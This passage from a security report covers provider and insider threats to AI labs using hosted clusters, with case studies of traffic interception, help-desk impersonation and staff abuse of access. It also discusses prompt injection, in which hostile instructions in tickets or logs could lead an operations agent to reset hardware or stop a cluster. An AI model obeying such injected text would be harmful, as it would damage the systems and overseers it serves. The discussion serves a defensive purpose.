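### What control of the network permits

Network controllers set which machines can communicate and which route their traffic takes. An administrator can use them to cut off a server, which the lab would notice immediately, or to send a copy of the server's traffic elsewhere, which the lab probably wouldn't notice. Encryption hides the contents of the copied traffic unless the administrator can also interfere with how the two ends identify each other.

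A 2023 case involved that kind of interference. Jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, had moved its servers to Germany because of the risk of surveillance in Russia. It rented one physical server from Hetzner and two virtual ones from Linode. On October 16 its administrator saw a warning that a certificate had expired. A certificate is the file that users' software checks to confirm it has reached the right server. But the certificates on the servers were all up to date.

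*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that something outside the servers was answering connections on the main messaging port, decrypting them and passing them on. On an affected Linode server, traffic to that port stopped one network step earlier than traffic to other ports. The Hetzner server lost its network link for 19 seconds on July 18, the day someone obtained new certificates in the service's name. The investigators found no sign of a break-in on the servers.

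The investigators confirmed about 90 days of interception. Other unauthorized certificates dated from April 18, so the interception may have lasted six months. Whoever was responsible could read and alter messages, or send them as any user, without knowing a password. The interception stopped shortly after the investigators started their tests and wrote to both providers.

ValdikSS inferred that someone had reconfigured both companies' networks to intercept the traffic, which fits the measurements well. The evidence about who ordered it is much thinner. ValdikSS believed that German police had compelled the providers, and thought an intrusion into both networks was possible but much less likely. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also considers the German state the likely source, but raises the possibility that the companies voluntarily cooperated with someone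 else's request. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* says it is not clear who did it or why. Neither provider nor Germany's domestic intelligence agency had replied to The Record by the time it published *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*.

Jabber.ru's administrators had full control of their operating systems throughout, but the service's traffic was still intercepted. Ordinary encryption didn't protect it because certificate issuers typically check only that an applicant controls the traffic to a domain name, which the interceptor did. A lab can lower this risk by monitoring the public logs of new certificates, which would have revealed the jabber.ru certificates on the first day. For connections between its own servers, it can go further and accept only certificates it issued itself.

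The fast network between accelerators, often called the fabric, carries much of its traffic by remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the second machine's operating system. The fabric controller assigns machines to groups, so an administrator could add an unwanted machine to the lab's group or remove a needed one. Removing a machine stops the job, but an added one might go unnoticed unless the lab checks the membership list. The added machine would still need the right permissions to read anything.

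The Foundation for American Innovation says that accelerator fabrics lack the inspection points that ordinary security standards rely on. Its analysis assumes one owner and one tenant. In a hosted cluster, the lab has even less information because the provider usually runs the controller and keeps its logs.

### Storage, schedulers, keys and support

A stolen drive often contains only fragments of a file, but a storage administrator can copy the whole file. One easy way is to take a snapshot, a copy of a disk or storage volume at a given moment. Providers use snapshots for backups and recovery, so taking one looks routine, and it needn't slow the training job. The lab may see the snapshots it requests but not those the provider makes internally. Encryption under a key the provider can't use makes the copy unreadable, but an administrator can still delete the checkpoints, which the lab would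 discover when it next needed one.

The cluster scheduler decides which jobs run on which servers. Guo and Tomlinson name Slurm, which is common in clusters modeled on scientific supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which has spread from cloud computing. A scheduler administrator can read job settings, which sometimes include passwords, and can cancel a job or start another program on the same servers. The lab would see the cancellation, and it could find the extra program if it kept its own log of what runs on each machine and stored it where the provider can't edit it.

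Identity services verify who is logging in, and key services hold the keys that decrypt data. An administrator of the identity service may be able to create an account or add someone to a group with wider rights. The change should appear in a log, but the lab can catch it only if it can see the log and knows which entries to question.

Key-management services often keep keys in special hardware that never releases them, so an administrator can't copy a key. But someone who can change the access rules may still be able to make the service decrypt a file. A lab that encrypts its checkpoints with a provider-run service is therefore well protected against a lost drive but less so against the provider. Some labs may prefer to run the key service themselves and approve each request, though the servers then stop working if that service fails.

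Support consoles, the web pages in which support agents work, typically show account settings, past tickets and any files the customer attached, such as error logs with internal server names. Some let an agent change who can request physical work. A customer usually gets an email when an agent resets a login, but not when an agent only views the account. Even in colocation, where the lab runs almost everything else, the provider's ticket system can hold the list of people allowed into the cage.

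### NIST's three-way trust problem

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" in which users want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators want protection from malicious code and hostile tenants. One company may play two of these roles. For example, a lab that serves its own model from rented machines owns the model and has also promised its users privacy that depends partly on the operator.

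The draft counts threats to firmware, including the BMC's, among the most significant in an AI data center. For BMCs, it lists leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces, and attacks that move from the BMC to the server. It says attacks on UEFI become feasible once someone fully controls a rented bare-metal server or has taken over its BMC.

The draft is less specific about the people who operate these tools. It names employees, contractors and administrators as possible insiders, and recommends "zero trust", under which every user and device must repeatedly prove its right to access. That helps against stolen passwords, but an administrator with a real need for access would pass the checks. The draft's strongest protection against a dishonest operator is confidential computing, which it says isolates data from data center operators as well as from hackers. The public comment period closed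 on September 25, 2026, so a final version may be more detailed.

### AI agents with staff privileges

Providers have begun to give some administrative work to AI agents, which can read alerts, search logs and propose or carry out repairs. An agent can do whatever its account allows. If it uses an engineer's login, it has all of the engineer's rights, and its actions may look the same as the engineer's in the logs. A separate account lets the provider grant the agent fewer rights and trace what it did.

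Commercial products limit agents in different ways. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which entered preview in 2025, has a review mode, in which a person must approve each action, and an autonomous mode, in which it acts within the permissions of its own account. Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent, announced in December 2025, investigated faults and proposed fixes at launch, but engineers had to carry them out. Customers use both agents on their own rented cloud systems, so the products illustrate possible limits but don't show what the providers' internal agents can do.

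runZero 5.1, released in 2026, has a narrower role and added AI features for searching an inventory of networked devices and discovering new ones. A tool like this needn't be able to change a server, but even read-only access is sensitive when the inventory shows where all the BMCs are.

Guo and Tomlinson say that AI agents are also "insiders" because they are autonomous. The comparison is useful because an agent, like an employee, can misuse access it was legitimately given. But background checks make no sense for agents, and copies of the same agent are likely to share weaknesses, so a message that misleads one copy may mislead many.

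Guo and Tomlinson warn that language models are particularly vulnerable to prompt injection, because they have to handle untrusted input. In prompt injection, hidden or hostile instructions override the intended ones. An operations agent could encounter such instructions in its ordinary work, since it reads support tickets and error logs that customers or outsiders partly write. If the agent can only read, the worst result is probably a leak, but an agent that can also reset BMCs or change network rules could be tricked into stopping a cluster.

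The draft recommends human approval for critical actions, such as releasing a new model. The rule fits firmware updates and key releases at least as well. It works only if the tools block the agent's request until a person approves it. Telling the agent in its prompt to ask first is much weaker, since prompt injection may override that instruction too.

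## How outsiders deceive support desks and remote-hands services

An outsider with no badge or login can get into a hosted cluster through social engineering, which means deceiving someone who has access. The attacker needs only a support agent who believes a false story and uses their access to help, not a flaw in a BMC or a hypervisor.

Support desks are vulnerable to impostors because restoring access is part of their job. Customers who have lost their passwords can't log in to prove who they are, and they are often in a hurry, so an impostor's request can look just like a real one. An agent at a large provider may also never have spoken to the customer before. If the agent refuses a genuine customer during an outage, the customer complains immediately, but a complaint about helping an impostor may not come for days.

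### What the agent has to decide

Suppose a caller says she is an engineer at an AI lab and asks a technician to restart one of the lab's servers from a USB drive. The technician has to check who she is, and then whether she is allowed to request this. She might work for the lab but have permission only to report faults.

The agent also has to judge whether the requested action is safe. Restarting from a USB drive can bypass the passwords on the server's operating system, so it is dangerous even when the request comes from the right person. Finally, the agent needs to confirm the caller's answers through a source the caller doesn't control. A phone number she supplies during the call proves nothing, and neither does her manager's name if anyone can find it online.

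### The theft from Canadian Bitcoins

On October 1, 2013, someone started an online chat with staff at a colocation data center in Ottawa and claimed to be James Grant, the owner of Canadian Bitcoins, a bitcoin seller that kept its servers there. The impostor used the website's sales chat tool, according to DatacenterDynamics, and asked the staff to restart a server in recovery mode, which lets an owner who has lost the password get back in.

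The chat lasted nearly two hours. The Ottawa Citizen obtained a copy and found that nobody had asked the impostor to prove his identity (Miller, 2014, *Bitcoin Exchange Blames Data Center Provider for $100,000 Theft*). A support worker went into the locked cage around Grant's servers, plugged in a laptop and gave the impostor access. The thief then emptied a wallet of 149.94 bitcoins, worth about $100,000 when the story broke in March 2014.

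VICE's *Canada's Largest Bitcoin Heist Has Revealed the Need for Social Engineering Training* reports that Grant told the Citizen he would have needed a key card, a retina scan and a private code to get in in person, and would have had to pass two sets of locked doors. The impostor avoided these checks because the worker who opened the pen was already inside. A security consultant whom VICE interviewed assumed that the thief had inside knowledge, which is possible, but the thief seems to have needed little more than Grant's name and the location of his servers.

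The loss could have been much larger. CoinDesk's *Canadian Bitcoin Exchange Loses $100k in Unorthodox Attack* reports that Grant kept only some of the company's bitcoins on the server and the rest offline in a safety deposit box. HuffPost (2014) reported that customers lost nothing because the company held no bitcoins for them, and that Ottawa police were investigating the theft. A lab can't limit its losses in quite the same way, because a server has to hold all or part of the weights to run the model.

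Granite Networks ran the data center at the time, but the telecom company Rogers had announced days earlier that it was buying Granite. Miller quotes an email in which Rogers told customers that it did not yet fully control the site, and that it introduced its full security procedures once it did. Rogers also said it had reviewed its processes, but called the circumstances unique to this customer. Miller and CoinDesk report that Rogers offered Grant a credit, while DatacenterDynamics reports that it offered full compensation. Grant moved his equipment elsewhere.

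### The Linode support portal

The Linode theft happened a year and a half earlier and involved no known conversation with a support agent. Early on March 1, 2012, an intruder logged in to the web portal that Linode's staff used to help customers. Linode said in a statement, reproduced in Dynamoo's *Linode blamed for Bitcoin theft* (2012), that the intruder took over the accounts of eight customers, all with references to "bitcoin". The portal did not give access to credit card details or customers' passwords.

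The Linode intruder used support privileges to find customers who held bitcoins, then restarted their virtual machines and set new administrator passwords, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Thousands of Bitcoins stolen in a hack on Linode*. The Ottawa thief also got in by having a server restarted, but had to persuade a technician to do it.

The trading site Bitcoinica lost 43,554 bitcoins, a mining pool run by Marek Palatinus lost 3,094, and the programmer Gavin Andresen lost five, according to Zorinaq. SiliconANGLE's *Linode Breach Leads to Massive Heist of 46,000 BTC from Bitcoinica, Faucet* (2012) gives a slightly higher total of 46,703, worth almost $229,000 at the time.

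It remains unclear how the intruder obtained a support login. Linode's statement mentions "compromised credentials" but does not explain how they were compromised. Threatpost attributes the theft of a support representative's login to a flaw in the support interface. That would make it a technical break-in, so the case is weak evidence about deception. It is better evidence of what an impostor could do after tricking an agent into giving up a login, because Linode's portal evidently let one support account restart a customer's machine and change its password without the customer's approval.

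Linode restricted the stolen login and told Palatinus it was discussing policy changes, according to an email that stuxnet posted to a security mailing list (*linode.com hacked?*, 2012). By April, customers had to re-enter their passwords before changing contact details or user permissions (Schneier on Security, *Password Security at Linode*, 2012). Linode didn't present this as a response to the theft, and it would not have stopped someone using staff access. Andresen proposed a more useful change, bitcoin wallets that require two separate keys to release money.

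The thefts were discovered within hours because the bitcoins were gone. Someone who copied model weights through a support portal would leave the originals in place, and the lab might notice only an unexplained restart.

### The same failure in outsourced IT support

Companies also run help desks for their own employees, often through contractors. These desks reset logins, including those of the people who administer servers. An attacker who persuades the staff to reset a reliability engineer's account may reach the management plane without speaking to anyone at the data center.

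In July 2025 the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, which had run its help desk for more than a decade. Clorox alleges that on August 11, 2023, a criminal phoned the desk, posed as an employee and asked for a new password. The agent suggested connecting to the company's private network first. The caller replied, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent agreed to provide one, according to partial transcripts quoted in Carrier Management (2025).

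The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports that, over several calls that day, agents also allegedly reset the employee's multi-factor authentication, the proof of identity required in addition to a password. They allegedly changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes too, again without checking who was calling. The criminal allegedly used the account to study Clorox's network, then posed as an IT security employee and obtained privileged access in the same way.

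Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. It puts its losses at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs.

Clorox had told the desk to send callers to MyID, an automated verification and reset tool. If MyID was unavailable, agents were to ask for the name of the caller's manager and an account username. Clorox says agents ignored these instructions, but the backup check was weak anyway because a prepared impostor could have learned both answers. Agents were also supposed to email the employee and the manager after each reset, which could have exposed the fraud even after an impostor had passed the check. Clorox says agents never sent these emails.

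Cognizant rejects the blame. It says that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In a statement that Cyber Daily also reported, it called Clorox's security system "inept". Both companies may have been at fault, since an agent should not reset a login without checking the caller's identity, and a company can set up its systems so that one agent's mistake doesn't give an intruder access to the whole network.

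In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the case proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the contract limited damages except in cases such as gross negligence. The judge treated password and authentication resets as critical security functions, so the limit did not end the claim at this early stage. The court has not decided whether Clorox's account is true, but hosting companies with similar liability limits may have reason to take support procedures more seriously.

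The impostor at the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) was apparently better prepared. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament in July 2025 that the attackers got in on April 17 through "sophisticated impersonation". They posed as a particular person and had that person's details, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Norman said the point of entry involved a third party, but he did not name it or say exactly what its staff had done.

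M&S discovered the intrusion two days later and estimated that it would reduce profits by £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Norman said that about 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on the company's systems, and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. Early in the recovery, M&S required everyone working on its systems to be inside a protected data center. This made impersonating someone by phone much less useful to an attacker, though Norman acknowledged that the rule also slowed the recovery.

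Okta, whose software manages employee logins for other companies, warned about such calls in *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023). Several of its American customers had reported callers who asked help desks to reset every authentication factor on an administrator's account. The callers seemed either to have the administrator's password or to be able to get around it, so the second factor was the main remaining barrier. Once they controlled the most powerful type of account, they could weaken login rules and pose as other employees. Okta listed internet addresses that the attackers had used between July 29 and August 19, 2023. The Clorox calls fell within those three weeks and involved resets of an Okta account, but Okta didn't name the affected customers.

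Okta's most useful recommendation was to stop ordinary help-desk staff from resetting administrators' accounts, because a caller can't talk an agent into a reset the agent has no permission to make. Okta also advised companies to send an alert whenever someone resets all of an account's authentication factors, to require a second approval before granting powerful rights, and to check callers visually.

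### Cloned voices

Software that clones a person's voice has improved a great deal since Okta's warning. Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, judges that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". A study that Biometric Update covered in September 2025 also found that clones can sound as real as human voices.

Some listening tests are slightly more encouraging. ValidSoft, which has a commercial interest in voice security, summarizes a study in which people were right 61.3% of the time about voices from commercial generators and 76.8% of the time about the easiest type of synthetic voice to spot. A software detector was right 94.5% of the time. But if one call in 1,000 were fake and the detector were equally accurate on real and fake voices, it would raise about 58 false alarms for each impostor it caught, and agents at a busy desk would soon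 learn to ignore it.

Checking a caller by video may not solve the problem. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) reviews earlier research in which people could only guess whether still portraits were real, although in one large study they identified fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time when shown video with sound. Lyu reports that synthetic faces and full-body performances also improved dramatically during 2025, so Okta's advice to check callers visually probably offers less protection now than it did in 2023.

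There is less evidence about help desks. The security company Group-IB lists remote-work help desks among the targets most at risk from voice fraud, according to Biometric Update. PYMNTS's *Scientists Say AI Voices Now Match Humans* cites a more than fourfold increase in impersonation scams since 2020, as reported by the U.S. Federal Trade Commission. That figure covers impersonation scams of all kinds, and neither source measures how often cloned voices deceive help-desk agents.

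Impostors have also succeeded without a cloned voice. The Ottawa thief used text chat, and the Clorox caller, if the transcripts are accurate, faced no check that a cloned voice would have helped to pass. A cloned voice helps most when the support agent knows the real person, as a night-shift technician might know a lab's on-call engineer. Providers should therefore not treat a familiar voice as proof of identity.

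### A request procedure for an AI rack

Suppose a lab keeps a rack of GPU servers in a colocation hall. At two in the morning one server loses its network connection, and someone asks the provider's remote-hands staff to unplug and reconnect its network card. The provider could handle the request in five steps.

| Step | What it stops | Cost during an outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named requesters | Strangers, former employees and staff asking for work outside their role | The job waits if nobody on the list is available |
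| Signed ticket | Forged emails, chat requests and tickets that someone has altered | Minutes, or longer if the signing system is also down |
| Call-back on a stored number | Impostors who know the right names or use a cloned voice | Minutes if someone answers |
| Acts never done on request | Persuasion to bypass a login or hand over data | Often hours, while the lab sends its own engineer |
| Delay for risky acts | Fraud that the lab would notice if it had time | The full waiting period |

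The lab first gives the provider a list of people who may request work and what each may ask for. An on-call engineer might be allowed to request a cable repair but not the removal of a drive. The list needs to include at least one person on every shift, and the lab has to remove people the day they leave. The list alone would not have stopped the Ottawa theft, because Grant's name would presumably have been on it.

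The ticket should therefore carry a digital signature made with a key that only the requester holds, preferably on a small hardware device. The signature should cover the server's serial number, the exact work and the permitted hours, so nobody can change a request to reconnect a card into a request to replace a drive. The technician's software should check the signature separately from the support console. Otherwise an intruder who controls the console, as at Linode, could mark a false ticket as valid. The lab should keep a spare signing device somewhere that does not depend on the cluster.

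The agent then ends the conversation and calls a number that the lab registered earlier. The person who answers should need only a few minutes to confirm the serial number and the work. Five-minute calls would take about two and a half hours of staff time a day at 30 hands-on repairs a day, the upper end of the earlier estimate for 100,000 GPUs.

A call-back fails if the attacker controls the number. The Logic describes Canadian lawsuits alleging that an impersonator got a phone company to reassign a customer's number. Reports of such fraud in Canada fell from 200 to 71 between comparable periods after phone companies introduced text alerts and stronger checks. Calling the lab's staffed operations center is safer than calling one engineer's mobile phone. The provider also shouldn't accept approval for work through a stored number that was changed the same day, since the Clorox caller allegedly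 had a phone number changed too.

Support and remote-hands staff should refuse some requests, however convincing they are. For an AI rack, these would include requests to connect a laptop or USB drive that the requester describes, start a server in recovery mode, reset a BMC password or read out login details. With a fixed list, staff don't have to decide at two in the morning whether an unusual request is safe. If the lab needs one of these things done, it sends its own engineer, who has to pass the checks at the door. This could turn a short outage into one of several hours, especially if the nearest engineer lives far away, so the lab should have an engineer within reach of each site.

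Other acts are risky but sometimes necessary, such as removing a drive, changing the list of requesters or installing new firmware. The provider can wait a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, before carrying these out, and notify every named requester when the wait begins. The notice should be automatic, because support agents can forget to send it. Reconnecting a network card doesn't need a delay.

Delaying a repair does little harm when only a few servers are out of action. If three of the 30 daily repairs each waited a full day, about three servers, or 24 GPUs out of 100,000, would be idle at any time. But if the fault is in a storage controller that the whole training job needs, thousands of accelerators may sit idle for that day. Staff will then face heavy pressure to skip the delay, and an impostor can create the same pressure by inventing an emergency. Any exception should need approval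 from a second person at the lab, through a channel that the requester doesn't control.

The provider's software should not unlock the cage or release the work order until the required steps are complete. A tired agent then can't skip the call-back, and a bribed agent will find it harder to fake the call.

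## Recorded abuses of access by provider staff

The support workers in the Ottawa and Clorox cases apparently believed they were helping a customer. Other people with similar access have misused it on purpose. The cases below come from companies that handled other people's email, messages, money or machines. None involved an AI lab's model weights, but the people held jobs much like those at an AI host. They include two site reliability engineers, a group of outsourced support agents, a developer at a company that connects banks to a payment network, and a security guard. Some of them confessed or lost at trial, while others face allegations that no court has tested.

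### Snooping for private reasons

Google dismissed David Barksdale, a 27-year-old site reliability engineer, in July 2010. His job gave him access to databases of emails, chat logs and other user data, according to CRN's *Google Engineer Fired In Teen Cyber-Stalking, Privacy Flap*. He allegedly read the emails and chats of four teenagers he had met through a Seattle technology group, and looked through their call records from Google Voice, the company's phone service. He also boasted about how much he could access of users' communications, according to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*.

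Google seems to have found out because the teenagers and their parents complained. The website Gawker, the source of many of the details, alleged that the snooping had started months earlier. According to *Google fires engineer for violating privacy policies* (2010), Google confirmed only that it had dismissed Barksdale for breaking its "strict internal privacy policies". Google also acknowledged firing one other employee for a similar breach of trust, and promised to monitor its staff more closely.

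Reyes Ruiz, who worked on Yahoo's mail engineering team, admitted breaking into about 6,000 accounts, mainly to find sexual images and videos, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Yahoo Software Engineer Pleads Guilty To Using Work Access To Hack*. His targets included younger women who were his friends and colleagues. He cracked users' passwords and used Yahoo's internal systems, then used the Yahoo accounts to get into the same people's accounts at Apple, Facebook, Dropbox and other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Account-Snooping Yahoo Engineer Escapes Jail Time* dates the intrusions to 2012 through 2015 and reports that he kept up to 4,000 images and videos.

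After Yahoo noticed suspicious activity, Ruiz destroyed the computer and hard drive where he had stored the images. A grand jury indicted him in April 2019, and he pleaded guilty that September. He received five years of probation, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Yahoo! Employee Avoids Jail After Hacking User Accounts*.

Nobody seems to have paid or pressured either man. A lab that worries only about spies may overlook this kind of insider, who has no interest in the model's weights but might want to read what a particular person typed into a chatbot.

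### Twitter and the Saudi government

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of the San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), the Ninth Circuit's opinion on his appeal, describes what followed.

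Binasaker first asked for ordinary help, such as getting the prince's account verified. That December, in London, he gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. The two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

Soon afterward Abouammo began looking up that account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. He checked the account repeatedly until February 2015. That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more payments of $100,000 followed after Abouammo left Twitter in May.

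Abouammo was not authorized to look at users' private information, according to WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*, but the tool allowed him to. Twitter said in 2019 that it restricted sensitive account information to a limited group of trained and vetted employees. In 2015, however, Abouammo could see it even though he was a media manager with little apparent need for it.

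Prosecutors argued that Abouammo used encrypted messages to pass on what he found, but investigators never recovered them. The trial judge saw no direct evidence that he had passed on the information, but did see "a significant amount of circumstantial evidence". In August 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing, and he left prison in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court overturned one conviction, for falsifying an invoice, because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's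 obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

Ali Alzabarah, a site reliability engineer at Twitter, met Binasaker in May 2015. Prosecutors allege that from May 21 to November 18 he viewed the data of more than 6,000 users. Saudi law enforcement had already filed emergency requests with Twitter for information about at least 33 of the usernames. A government can evidently use an employee to get data it is also seeking through official channels.

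The appeals court cites a New York Times article reporting that Twitter received a warning in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. When managers confronted him, he said he had looked at the data out of curiosity. He left the building on December 2 and flew out of the country the next day, resigning by email on the way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* reports that American prosecutors charged him in November 2019, when they believed he was in Saudi Arabia. Confronting him may have been fair to a possibly innocent employee, but it gave him a chance to leave before anyone could arrest him.

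At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that her brother, an aid worker, had run a satirical Twitter account critical of the Saudi government. She said he had been detained and tortured because of it and had since disappeared. The appeals court did not link his detention to a particular lookup, but her testimony still illustrates the danger when a government can identify the person behind an anonymous account.

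### Coinbase's outsourced support agents

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase hired outside companies to answer customers' questions. One was TaskUs, a Texas firm with a service center in Indore, India. Criminals paid support agents there for customers' details, then posed as Coinbase employees and persuaded customers to hand over cryptocurrency. The scheme affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated it could cost up to $400 million.

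The most detailed account comes from a class-action lawsuit against TaskUs, described in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that one agent began stealing data in September 2024 and helped recruit colleagues, including team leaders and managers. She allegedly photographed customers' accounts with her phone, sometimes 200 times in a day, and had data on more than 10,000 customers when TaskUs caught her. The buyers allegedly paid $200 a picture, which would come to $40,000 on her busiest days, so they may not have paid that price for every picture.

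Taking photographs bypasses software that blocks downloads or outgoing email. The support system would record which accounts the agent opened, but opening accounts was part of her job. A phone could capture training secrets or a customer's prompts, but it would be useless for copying model weights.

Coinbase and TaskUs agree that some agents stole data, but who else took part and when the breach happened are disputed. The plaintiffs cite a former employee's claim that TaskUs fired 226 people in Indore in January 2025 because it couldn't identify everyone involved. TaskUs calls the lawsuit's allegations meritless and says it found only two employees who stole data. It has also alleged, without giving details, that Coinbase employees took part. Coinbase dated the breach to late December 2024, more than three months after the date the plaintiffs give.

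It isn't clear whether Coinbase or TaskUs noticed the improper access first. In its *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to customers, Coinbase says its monitoring detected "a small number of individuals" who had improperly accessed customer information. TaskUs says it reported the activity to Coinbase immediately. Both accounts could be true if each company found part of the problem.

The stolen data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and transaction histories, but not passwords or the private keys that control customers' funds. Because the support agents could not access those, the criminals had to deceive each customer separately, but the losses were still large.

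Coinbase announced the breach in May 2025, after someone demanded $20 million to keep quiet. It refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. That December its chief executive said a former customer service agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). An unnamed person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2025) that the hackers had also targeted several other outsourcing firms, in some cases successfully.

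### The sale of a login in Brazil

C&M Software connects Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems, including the instant-payment system Pix. In March 2025 someone approached one of its workers, João Nazareno Roque, in a São Paulo bar and paid him roughly $1,000 for his login. In May the attackers paid him about $2,000 more to enter commands that gave them remote access. Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025), a security company, compiled this timeline from press reports. Greig, in *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*, gives a slightly lower total of about $2,700.

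Apura Cyber Intelligence calls Roque a junior developer, while Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025) describes him as an outsourced IT operator. Either way, he was a fairly junior worker at a supplier, and the banks whose money the group stole had probably never heard of him.

The theft began shortly after two in the morning on Monday, June 30. Over the next five hours, the group made 166 transfers to 29 companies and 79 individuals from the account that BMP Money Plus, a C&M customer, held at the central bank. Police put BMP's loss at 541 million reais, or about $97 million. Estimates of the total loss for all victims range from $72 million to more than $700 million.

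The payment system accepted the transfers because they carried valid signatures. C&M's customers generally shared their signing keys with the company so that it could process their payments, and Apura Cyber Intelligence thinks the intruders probably reached those keys through C&M's systems. Roque's login may not have been enough, since there are signs that the group also used other credentials. A lab that lets its provider hold the keys to its encrypted weights faces the same danger.

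C&M apparently did not notice the remote access in the weeks before the theft. Shortly after midnight on the night of the theft, a cryptocurrency firm saw unusual purchases and tightened its own checks. At four in the morning, an employee of another bank phoned a BMP executive about an unexpected transfer of 18 million reais. The executive found more transfers under way and called C&M at five, but BMP did not stop them until about seven.

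Police arrested Roque on July 3, and he confessed. C&M says that no technical flaw in its systems played a part and that someone used social engineering to get the login from its employee. That description understates his role, since he took money twice. If the police account is right, the group paid him less than 0.004% of what it took from BMP alone. The value of what a worker can reach may therefore be a poor guide to the bribe that worker would need.

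### Former and departing staff

Some people have done the damage after their jobs ended. Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from the network equipment company Cisco in April 2018. Five months later he got into Cisco's Amazon cloud account and deleted 456 virtual machines that ran its Webex Teams meeting software. More than 16,000 customer accounts went down, some for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on staff time to repair the damage and refunded more than $1 million to customers. Ramesh pleaded guilty and received a two-year prison sentence.

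In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the networking equipment maker Ubiquiti, stole gigabytes of the company's data. He had administrative rights over its cloud accounts and set some of the logs there to expire after a day. Ubiquiti put him on the team responding to the breach, and while on it he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded about $2 million.

Sharp had hidden his location with a privacy service, but an internet outage at his home briefly exposed his real address. After the FBI searched his house in March 2021, he posed as a whistleblower and told reporters that Ubiquiti had covered up the breach, and the company's share price fell by about a fifth. In 2023 he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to six years in prison. Letting the people with the most access investigate an incident alone is risky, because one of them may have caused it.

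Opexus, a software company that helps U.S. federal agencies handle public records requests and other case files, fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter on February 18, 2025. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases of government information within roughly an hour of being fired, and asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. They charged both brothers that December. The brothers had served prison sentences for earlier computer crimes, including one against the State Department.

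If the allegations are true, Opexus needed to revoke the brothers' access before telling them they were losing their jobs. Cisco had months to revoke access and still missed at least one way in. Revoking access in time is harder for a hosted AI cluster, because the provider or its staffing agency decides when a technician leaves, and the lab may not hear about it until later.

### The Icelandic burglaries

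Burglars broke into data centers in Iceland in December 2017 and January 2018 and took about 600 bitcoin-mining computers worth almost $2 million. Police arrested 11 people, including a security guard suspected of helping from the inside. In 2019, a court sentenced the main organizer, Sindri Thor Stefansson, to four and a half years in prison.

The burglars wanted hardware that could earn money anywhere with cheap electricity, so they did not need to read any data. Accelerators are also valuable and easy to resell. A thief who takes a server for its chips may unknowingly take drives that hold model files, and the lab would have to treat the loss as a possible theft of weights.

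### Capital One and the former Amazon engineer

In 2019 Paige Thompson took the personal data of about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians who had applied for credit cards from Capital One. The bank kept the data on Amazon's cloud. People sometimes describe the theft as the work of a cloud insider because Thompson had once worked for Amazon as an engineer.

The evidence doesn't support that description. Thompson had left Amazon in 2016. Prosecutors said she built a tool to search for badly configured Amazon customer accounts, and she got into Capital One's through a misconfigured firewall. An outsider with the same skills could have done it. Her time at Amazon may have taught her where to look, but there is no sign that she used a login, key or contact from that job. Capital One learned of the theft in July 2019 from a stranger who had seen signs of it online, and a jury convicted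 her in 2022.

A correctly configured firewall would have protected Capital One, but stricter screening or supervision of Amazon's staff would not have.

### The cases side by side

| Person or group | Role and access | Act | How it came to light | How long it lasted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barksdale, Google | Site reliability engineer with access to user databases | Allegedly read four teenagers' messages | Complaints from the families | Allegedly months | Dismissed in 2010 |
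| Ruiz, Yahoo | Mail engineer with access to internal systems | Broke into about 6,000 accounts | Yahoo saw suspicious activity | 2012 to 2015 | Guilty plea, five years' probation |
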